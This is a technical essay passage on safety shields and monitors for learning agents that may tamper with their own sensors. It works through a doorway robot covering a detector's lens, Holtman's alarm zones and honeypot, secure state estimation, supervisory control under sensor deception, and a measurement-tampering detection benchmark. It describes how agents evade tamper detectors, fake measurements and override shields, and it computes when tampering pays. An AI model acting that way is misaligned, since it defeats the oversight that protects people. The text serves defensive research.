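Adding modes multiplies the number of states, but the effect on the number of supports depends on whether the shield can work out the current mode. Junges and colleagues' small maze has roughly $2^{30}$ supports without any sensor modes. If it gains one sensor with two modes and the agent's actions always reveal the mode, each support contains cells in only one mode, and the number of supports doubles to about 2.1 billion. If the mode can change unnoticed, a support can contain cells in both modes, and there are up to $2^{60}$ supports, or about $10^{18}$.

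Having several sensors makes this worse, since three sensors with three modes each have 27 combinations of modes. Even without modes, Scarbro and Mangal could not compute a support shield for their 344-state version of *Refuel* because it had too many reachable supports.

Splitting the model could help somewhat. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* divides a model by area, and also suggests separating the agent's position from a moving obstacle's, or fuel from collisions. Dividing it by sensor mode would be a natural addition. If the lens might be covered, the shield for the covered part would block entry even if the shield for the uncovered part allowed it. However, the combined shields could block every route to the goal, as in the tiger problem.

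Modelling interference has a more basic drawback when interference is always possible and undetectable. If the lens can become covered at any step without the shield being able to tell, O′ remains possible after every "clear" report, so the robot never gets in. The puddle trick no longer helps, because the lens could have become covered between the "person" report and the "clear" one. An avoid-only shield would let the robot wait forever, and a reach-avoid shield would have no winning region.

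Könighofer and colleagues describe the same dilemma for ordinary faults. Leaving out sensor failures is too optimistic, and assuming that sensors always fail is too pessimistic to be useful, so they recommend giving failures a probability. This works for a sensor that breaks down at a steady rate but less well for interference, because the agent's policy determines how often interference happens and a threshold on the resulting probability can reward the agent for blinding the sensors.

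To keep the certainty that supports provide, a designer has to limit when the mode can change. For example, the designer might model only "hang up the cloth" and "drive through the puddle" as able to affect the lens. This also has to be true of the real robot, and physically protecting the sensor can help make it so.

### Can a designer list every way to interfere?

One objection is that nobody can model every way an agent might interfere with a sensor. A robot might cover a camera's lens with a cloth, breathe on it, shine a lamp into it, turn the camera, unplug it or change a setting in its software. A model that includes only these six methods gives no protection against any others.

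Part of the answer is that the avoid theorem needs coverage, so one broad entry can stand for many methods, and the designer does not need to know how likely each method is or exactly how it works. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) takes this approach to attacks on cars and aircraft. It gives each quantity two variables, one for its physical value and one for the value that the controller receives. Normally the model sets the controller's value equal to the physical one. To model an attack, the paper replaces that assignment with one that can produce any value. The model then covers a laser, a magnet and a false radio signal equally, because it describes only their effect.

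One of their examples is a car approaching an obstacle. The controller may accelerate only if the car could still brake in time afterwards. Suppose the car brakes at 8 m/s², accelerates at 2 m/s² and the controller makes a decision every half-second. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from the obstacle, and needs 25 metres to stop. The rule forbids acceleration if it uses the correct speed, but permits it if the speed sensor reports 10 m/s. If the controller then accelerates, half a second later the car is doing 21 m/s with less than 20 metres left and needs almost 28 to stop. An analysis that allows the sensor to report any speed covers this case even if nobody anticipated it.

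The same idea works for a support shield. The designer adds a mode called "unreliable", in which every report is possible whatever the facts are. The theorem allows no error in the observation function, but the designer can store the next report in the state, which makes the choice of report a transition. Listing reports that never occur is then harmless for an avoid specification. Junges and colleagues use a similar reduction, in which observations depend only on the state.

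The designer can also deny by default, listing only the actions that certainly cannot interfere with a sensor and modelling every other action as one that may lead to "unreliable". This covers a method of interference that the designer forgot if it uses an action that is not on the list.

This reply answers much of the objection, but it makes trust in a sensor hard to restore. Once a sensor may be unreliable, its own reports cannot show that it is working, since an unreliable sensor can produce any of them. Even the false alarm that earlier showed the lens was uncovered no longer proves anything. The robot needs some other transition back to "intact", such as an inspection by a technician. And if the designer cannot put "wait" on the list of harmless actions, the robot again never gets in.

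There are also things that the broad mode does not cover:

- **Sensors that the designer thought were safe.** Xiang and colleagues allow any value, but only for the sensors that the analyst has named as vulnerable.
- **Effects on the world.** In their model, an attack changes what the controller receives and does not directly change the physics. A robot that props open a side door to block the camera's view also lets people into the corridor, and the model needs a separate transition for that.
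- **The shield itself.** If the robot can overwrite the stored support with {C}, no sensor mode will help, because the calculation that uses the modes is no longer in control.
- **Actions wrongly listed as harmless.** If the robot can splash the lens by braking hard, and "brake" is on the list, the support will be too small after a splash.

An incomplete list is worse against a learning agent than against random faults. A model that covers nine of ten equally common faults prevents most of the harm, but if it covers nine of ten methods of interference, an agent that finds the tenth can use it on every visit. At the doorway with the detector that never misses a person, that means 200 harmful entries per 1,000 visits, as many as with no modes. Agents can find such gaps during training, as the REALab agents did when they learned to evade the tampering detector.

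## How far do protected zones, extra sensors and tamper detectors help?

A shield that models interference needs some limit on when its sensors can become unreliable. A designer can set that limit by guarding the sensor. Extra sensors can reduce the damage from one corrupted sensor, and software may be able to detect when the readings no longer match the facts.

### A zone with an alarm

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a car factory. Its computer stands in a separate building with 5 metres of mostly empty space on every side. Sensors like those in a burglar alarm watch this *safety zone*. If any object enters, they alert people who can respond, and the agent's reward function subtracts a penalty. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, uses a second zone to protect the sensor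 that determines the agent's reward, in this case a paperclip counter. The reward at each step is

$$R = \min(M, \text{count}) - \beta \times B \times \text{breach}.$$

Here *count* is the counter's reading, and $M$ is a cap set at a high estimate of what the agent could really produce. *Breach* is 1 while the alarm is on and 0 otherwise. $B$ is the most the agent could earn in total by making the counter read $M$ at every step, and $\beta$ is the penalty factor. Without the cap, an agent that could set the counter to $10^{10000}$ would do so even for a 1% chance of success.

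Suppose the agent can gain at most $B$ by tampering with the counter, and its plan has a 1% chance of setting off the alarm. If $\beta$ is 200, the expected penalty is $0.01 \times 200B = 2B$, so the agent expects to lose at least $B$. Tampering can benefit the agent on average only if the chance of detection is below $1/\beta$, which here is 0.5%.

The doorway robot needs no cap, because it receives a reward of at most 1 per visit. Over 1,000 visits, $B$ is 1,000, and the penalty for a detected breach is 200,000. If the robot covers the detector's lens once and leaves the cloth there, it gains 220 entries. With a 1% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 2,000, so the robot does better to leave the lens alone. Covering the lens would increase its expected reward only if the chance of detection were below 0.11%.

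A larger $\beta$ would deter a stealthier agent, but Holtman warns against an extremely large one because the agent would divert resources from its task to building defences around the zones, which could endanger bystanders. The zone's size is also a matter of judgment. Holtman compares the 5 metres to a safety factor of 3 in bridge design, which partly covers risks that engineers cannot calculate.

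#### When the agent misjudges the risk

The penalty deters an agent only to the extent that the agent expects to trigger it. In a thought experiment by Holtman, the agent paints pink polka dots on one of its mobile robots and drives it into the computer building to inject false production data. The agent has no training examples of how the breach sensors respond to such a robot, and it wrongly predicts a 0.027% chance per step of triggering the penalty. With a penalty factor of 200, the agent expects to lose only $0.054B$ per step inside. If tampering could gain it nearly $B$, a break-in lasting up to 18 steps would seem worthwhile. The radar detects the robot when it enters, but the agent does not correct its estimate in time, and the factory explodes 12 steps later.

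Holtman considers this sequence of errors unlikely, because predicting that radar will detect a robot looks easy compared with what a self-driving car has to predict. But a learning agent can ignore the penalty without making any strange prediction. Suppose the robot learns only from the rewards it has received, and the alarm misses 99% of the visits on which the robot covers the lens. The robot will then cover the lens 99 times on average before its first penalty. Those visits include about 20 entries into an occupied corridor, and from every visit the robot learns that covering the lens increases its reward.

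A shield could instead use the breach signal directly, blocking entry whenever the alarm is on. This works whatever the agent expects, but it requires a good alarm. If the robot covers the lens on every visit and the alarm catches 99% of these breaches, the robot enters an occupied corridor on 2 of 1,000 visits. If the alarm catches only 1%, it does so on 198. A designer can combine the block with the penalty, which can deter a well-informed agent even when the alarm is poor. If the alarm is good, the block can also stop a badly informed agent.

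#### What protects the breach sensors?

Holtman places the breach sensors inside the zones they monitor, so anything that comes close enough to damage one should set off the alarm first. To protect the data links, he suggests strong encryption and a regular "heartbeat" message, whose absence would reveal a cut cable.

A protected zone addresses attacks that require something to enter it, but it does not stop a robot from shining a lamp into a camera from 6 metres away. Holtman names fake scenes in front of the production sensor as the main remaining failure, and he relies on people to find and close such loopholes by updating the reward function. At the doorway, a photograph hung across the corridor beyond the edge of the zone could fool the detector without breaching the zone.

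Some sensors also can have only a small protected zone, or none. The robot's route runs directly under the detector, so with a 5-metre zone, every entry would count as a breach, and every person who walked past would also set off the alarm. The designer would have to shrink the zone to a few centimetres or put the detector behind a grille. A camera mounted on the robot cannot have a zone that keeps the robot out.

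An intelligent agent might still find an easy way to fool the breach sensors. Holtman therefore adds a *honeypot*, a button that gives a reward greater than $B$ and has its own zone with the same kind of sensors. The penalty for a breach there is larger than the button's reward but smaller than the penalty for breaching the other zones. Suppose the button's reward is $2B$, the penalty for a breach at the button is $100B$, and the penalty for a breach elsewhere is $200B$. An agent whose trick works 99.9% of the time expects $1.9B$ from the button and at most $0.8B$ from the counter. It therefore goes to the button first, and pressing the button shuts it down. The agent has no reason to avoid this, because Holtman's design makes it plan as if the shutdown did not exist. But the honeypot exposes only tricks that defeat the breach sensors, and an agent can use a photograph outside the zone without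 defeating them.

### How many corrupted sensors can a system tolerate?

If a designer cannot fully protect one sensor, several sensors may together still reveal the true state. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study this problem for linear systems:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + a(t).$$

The vector $x(t)$ is the state, the matrix $A$ determines how it changes, and $C$ determines what each intact sensor reports. The attacker adds $a(t)$ to the reports, with any values they choose for up to $s$ sensors. A state is called *observable* if the intact sensors' readings over time are enough to determine it.

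The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) explains that without the limit $s$, adding sensors or observing for longer does not help, because every new reading can bring a new unknown attack value. With the limit, and if the attacker keeps to the same sensors, the readings determine the state if and only if it remains observable after any $2s$ sensors are removed. The survey credits this form of the result to Shoukry and Tabuada.

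The factor of 2 comes from comparing two explanations of the same readings. Each explanation consists of a state and a set of up to $s$ corrupted sensors, so all but at most $2s$ sensors are intact under both. If the sensors outside those $2s$ are always enough to determine the state, both explanations must have the same state. If not, two states can produce identical readings on those sensors. The attacker can then make half of the other $2s$ sensors report as if the system were in the other state, and nobody can tell which half is corrupted.

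Suppose three error-free cameras each count the people in the corridor. One person is inside, and the robot covers one camera, so the counts are 1, 1 and 0. If at most one camera is corrupted, someone must be there, because an empty corridor would mean that two cameras were wrong. If the robot covers two cameras, the counts are 1, 0 and 0, and the same reasoning leads to the wrong conclusion that the corridor is empty. With only two cameras, covering one gives counts of 1 and 0, so we can tell that one camera is corrupted but not which one. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a system with $p$ sensors cannot correct for more than $\lceil p/2 - 1 \rceil$ corrupted ones, which is one out of three or four, and two out of five.

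With three sensors, a shield sometimes cannot recover the true state even if only one sensor is corrupted. Suppose a shield needs the robot's distance from a doorway, and it has two distance sensors and a speedometer. Over three seconds, one distance sensor reads 4, 3 and 2 metres, and the other reads 6, 5 and 4. The speedometer reads 1 metre per second, which is consistent with both, so the shield cannot determine which distance sensor is wrong. The theorem's condition fails here because removing both distance sensors leaves only the speedometer, which cannot determine a distance. A third distance sensor would allow the shield to identify the wrong one.

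#### Majority voting with ordinary detectors

These exact results assume noiseless sensors, as *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) points out. Suppose the doorway has three copies of the original detector with independent errors, and a covered detector always reports "clear". The table gives figures per 1,000 visits for a majority rule, which requires at least two detectors to report "clear", and a unanimity rule, which requires all three to do so.

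| Lenses covered | Majority: entries | Majority: entries into an occupied corridor | Unanimity: entries | Unanimity: entries into an occupied corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 5.6 | 686 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 836 | 38 | 724 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 780 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |

With one lens covered, the majority rule leads to almost twice as many harmful entries as a single intact detector, which led to 20. The covered detector supplies one of the two "clear" reports the rule requires, so the robot can enter if either of the other detectors misses the person.

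The unanimity rule does better because it only has to keep the robot out when someone is there, which takes one "person" report, and doesn't need to establish the true state. With error-free sensors, one uncovered sensor would be enough to guarantee safety, while establishing the true state requires a majority. But the rule also causes more delay. When all the lenses are uncovered, the robot waits outside a clear corridor on 114 visits instead of 6. If a detector gets stuck on "person", the robot never enters. The robot also has more to gain from covering all three lenses, which raises its entries from 686 to 1,000.

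#### When one agent can reach every sensor

*Sparsity in control problems* gives two reasons to expect an attacker to corrupt only a few sensors: the sensors are spread over a large area, and the attacker has limited resources. Neither applies to the doorway, where the three detectors hang side by side and a robot that can cover one can cover the others with two more cloths. One splash from a puddle, one photograph or one change to shared software could also affect all three.

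The number of sensors is a poor measure of protection. A designer should ask how many of them the robot can corrupt by the same method or on the same trip. One detector behind a locked grille at the far end of the corridor may protect people better than two more above the door.

If the designer knows which sensors the robot can reach, the shield can ignore them and use the others. The theorem is useful when the designer can justify a limit on the number of corrupted sensors but doesn't know which ones they are. This condition fits a water network with sensors across a city better than a robot in a building.

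The same problem arises if the robot's motors are also untrustworthy. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) derives conditions for recovering a system's state when an attacker corrupts both its sensors and its inputs, but the conditions again limit how many of each can be corrupted.

### Supervisors that remain safe when reports are false

Supervisory control theory instead models deception by specifying which reports an attacker could change. The original observability test compares histories that look the same to a supervisor. *Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks* (Wakaiki, Tabuada and Hespanha, 2017) extends the test to histories that attacks could make look the same. If an attack on one history and an attack on another could produce the same reports, the rule must treat both histories alike.

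A supervisor can exactly enforce the rule "if the corridor is occupied, do not enter" if the detector is error-free and there is no attacker, but no supervisor can do so if an attacker can change the detector's output from "person" to "clear". *CA-Observability of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2026) is an example of continuing work on the conditions under which such rules can be enforced.

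A supervisor can still keep a system safe by enforcing a stricter rule. *Synthesis of Supervisors Robust Against Sensor Deception Attacks* (Meira-Góes, Lafortune and Marchand, 2020) presents a method for finding supervisors that keep a system out of dangerous states even if an attacker deletes real sensor reports and inserts false ones. The designer specifies which reports the attacker can change. If nothing else is known about the attacker, the method assumes an "all-out" strategy, in which the attacker can make any of these changes at any time. A supervisor that withstands this strategy also withstands any more limited one.

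Some earlier methods disabled every event under the supervisor's control once they detected an attack, so they offered no protection against attacks they could not detect. Meira-Góes and colleagues avoid the need for detection by treating the problem as a game between the attacker and the supervisor. Their construction contains every robust supervisor, so it also shows when none exists. As with the "unreliable" sensor mode, a robust supervisor at the doorway would never let the robot enter based on a compromised detector alone.

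#### When the attacker is the controlled agent

The attacker in this model sits between the sensors and the supervisor and only edits reports. A robot that interferes with its own shield edits reports and also chooses what happens next, and it may have its own camera and so know more than the supervisor. The guarantee still holds, because the supervisor has to keep the system safe for every permitted sequence of events combined with every possible edit, and the robot can only pick one of those combinations.

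The more serious difference is that the designer fixes the list of compromised reports in advance. An outside attacker who has broken into one data link may be unable to break into the next, but a robot can drive to another sensor, so the list has to depend on where the robot has been and what it has done. However, a supervisor can disable "cover the lens" if this is one of the robot's listed actions, whereas it cannot forbid an outsider's attack.

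All of this assumes that the robot cannot carry out an action the supervisor has disabled. *Dealing with sensor and actuator deception attacks in supervisory control* drops this assumption and considers an attacker who edits both sensor readings and commands. This is closer to the case of an agent that can alter its shield's sensor readings and override the shield's commands, though the attacker is still separate from the system under control.

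### Detecting that measurements no longer match the facts

Tamper detection is useful when nobody can predict which sensors an agent will corrupt. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models can be used to detect tampering. The researchers reasoned that a model which accurately predicts a set of measurements, including false ones, may contain information about the tampering that a designer can extract.

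They built four text datasets, in which several measurements are supposed to show whether some outcome has occurred.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in a simulated vault after a "protector" and a "robber" have run their code | The greatest shine and hardness in the vault, and its printed contents |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions |
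| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | The results of 5 to 10 test cases |

In one diamond example, the robber takes the diamond, but the measurements of hardness, shine and contents all indicate a diamond. A rock of the same hardness, still in the vault, spoofs the first measurement, and the protector has tampered with the other two by rewriting the functions that report them.

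Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the facts, and an untrusted part, where they may not. The detection methods receive no true labels for the untrusted part. They have to separate real successes from fake ones, in which every measurement is positive but the outcome did not occur. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random real success above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

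One baseline trained a model only on trusted examples, and another trained it to predict the measurements on all examples. The other methods mostly start from the second baseline and train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations:

- *Trusted probing* trains the probe to recognise successes in the trusted examples.
- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains it to recognise untrusted examples whose measurements disagree, which may be signs of incomplete tampering.
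- *Dirtiness probing* trains it to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake successes look stranger than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* first removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains the probe on trusted examples.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model instead of adding a probe. According to its formula, the training of the overall verdict leaves out untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive, since some of those are fake.

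No method worked well on every dataset. On the diamond data, four methods beat the baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how these four compare with a model trained on the true labels. According to its results section, none comes close, but according to its summary table, all four do. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best, followed by dirtiness probing and concept erasure. All three fell far short of the model trained on true labels, which was almost perfect. Some methods scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing beat the baselines but still fell clearly short of the model trained on true labels. On function correctness, the baselines beat the more elaborate methods, and the task was hard even for a model trained on the true labels.

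These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what detectors can do, but the benchmark's description of the problem has dated less. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and Roger and colleagues chose the smallest ones that predicted the measurements accurately. The diamond programs came from hand-written templates, and GPT-4 supplied the "facts" for the stories.

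#### A tamper detector is another sensor

A tamper detector also makes errors. Even if it ranks examples well, a shield needs a threshold to decide when to stop the robot, which Roger and colleagues do not address. In the diamond training data, one in five untrusted examples with all-positive measurements is fake. If a tamper detector had the same error rates as the doorway detector, 2.6% of the examples it let through would still be fake, the same risk as after one "clear" report.

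Tamper detection can also depend on failed tampering attempts. A probe for evidence of tampering learns from cases in which some measurements are wrong and others are right. If a robot covers one of three detectors, the detectors will often disagree when someone is in the corridor, and the probe can learn from those cases. A robot that always covers all three provides no such examples. The text properties and function correctness datasets lack cases in which a failed attempt leaves strong evidence, so Roger and colleagues consider them much less realistic.

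The benchmark's examples were also fixed, whereas the REALab agents had learned to evade a tampering detector that penalised them during training. Agents would still have a reason to evade the detector if it blocked actions instead of subtracting reward. If a blocked robot earns nothing and an undetected one earns 1 per entry, the robot still learns whichever way of covering the lens the detector misses. A designer could switch on the detector only after training, so that the robot has no chance to adapt to it. But the shield would then have to work without the detector during training, and the designer would have to switch the detector off again whenever the robot resumed learning.
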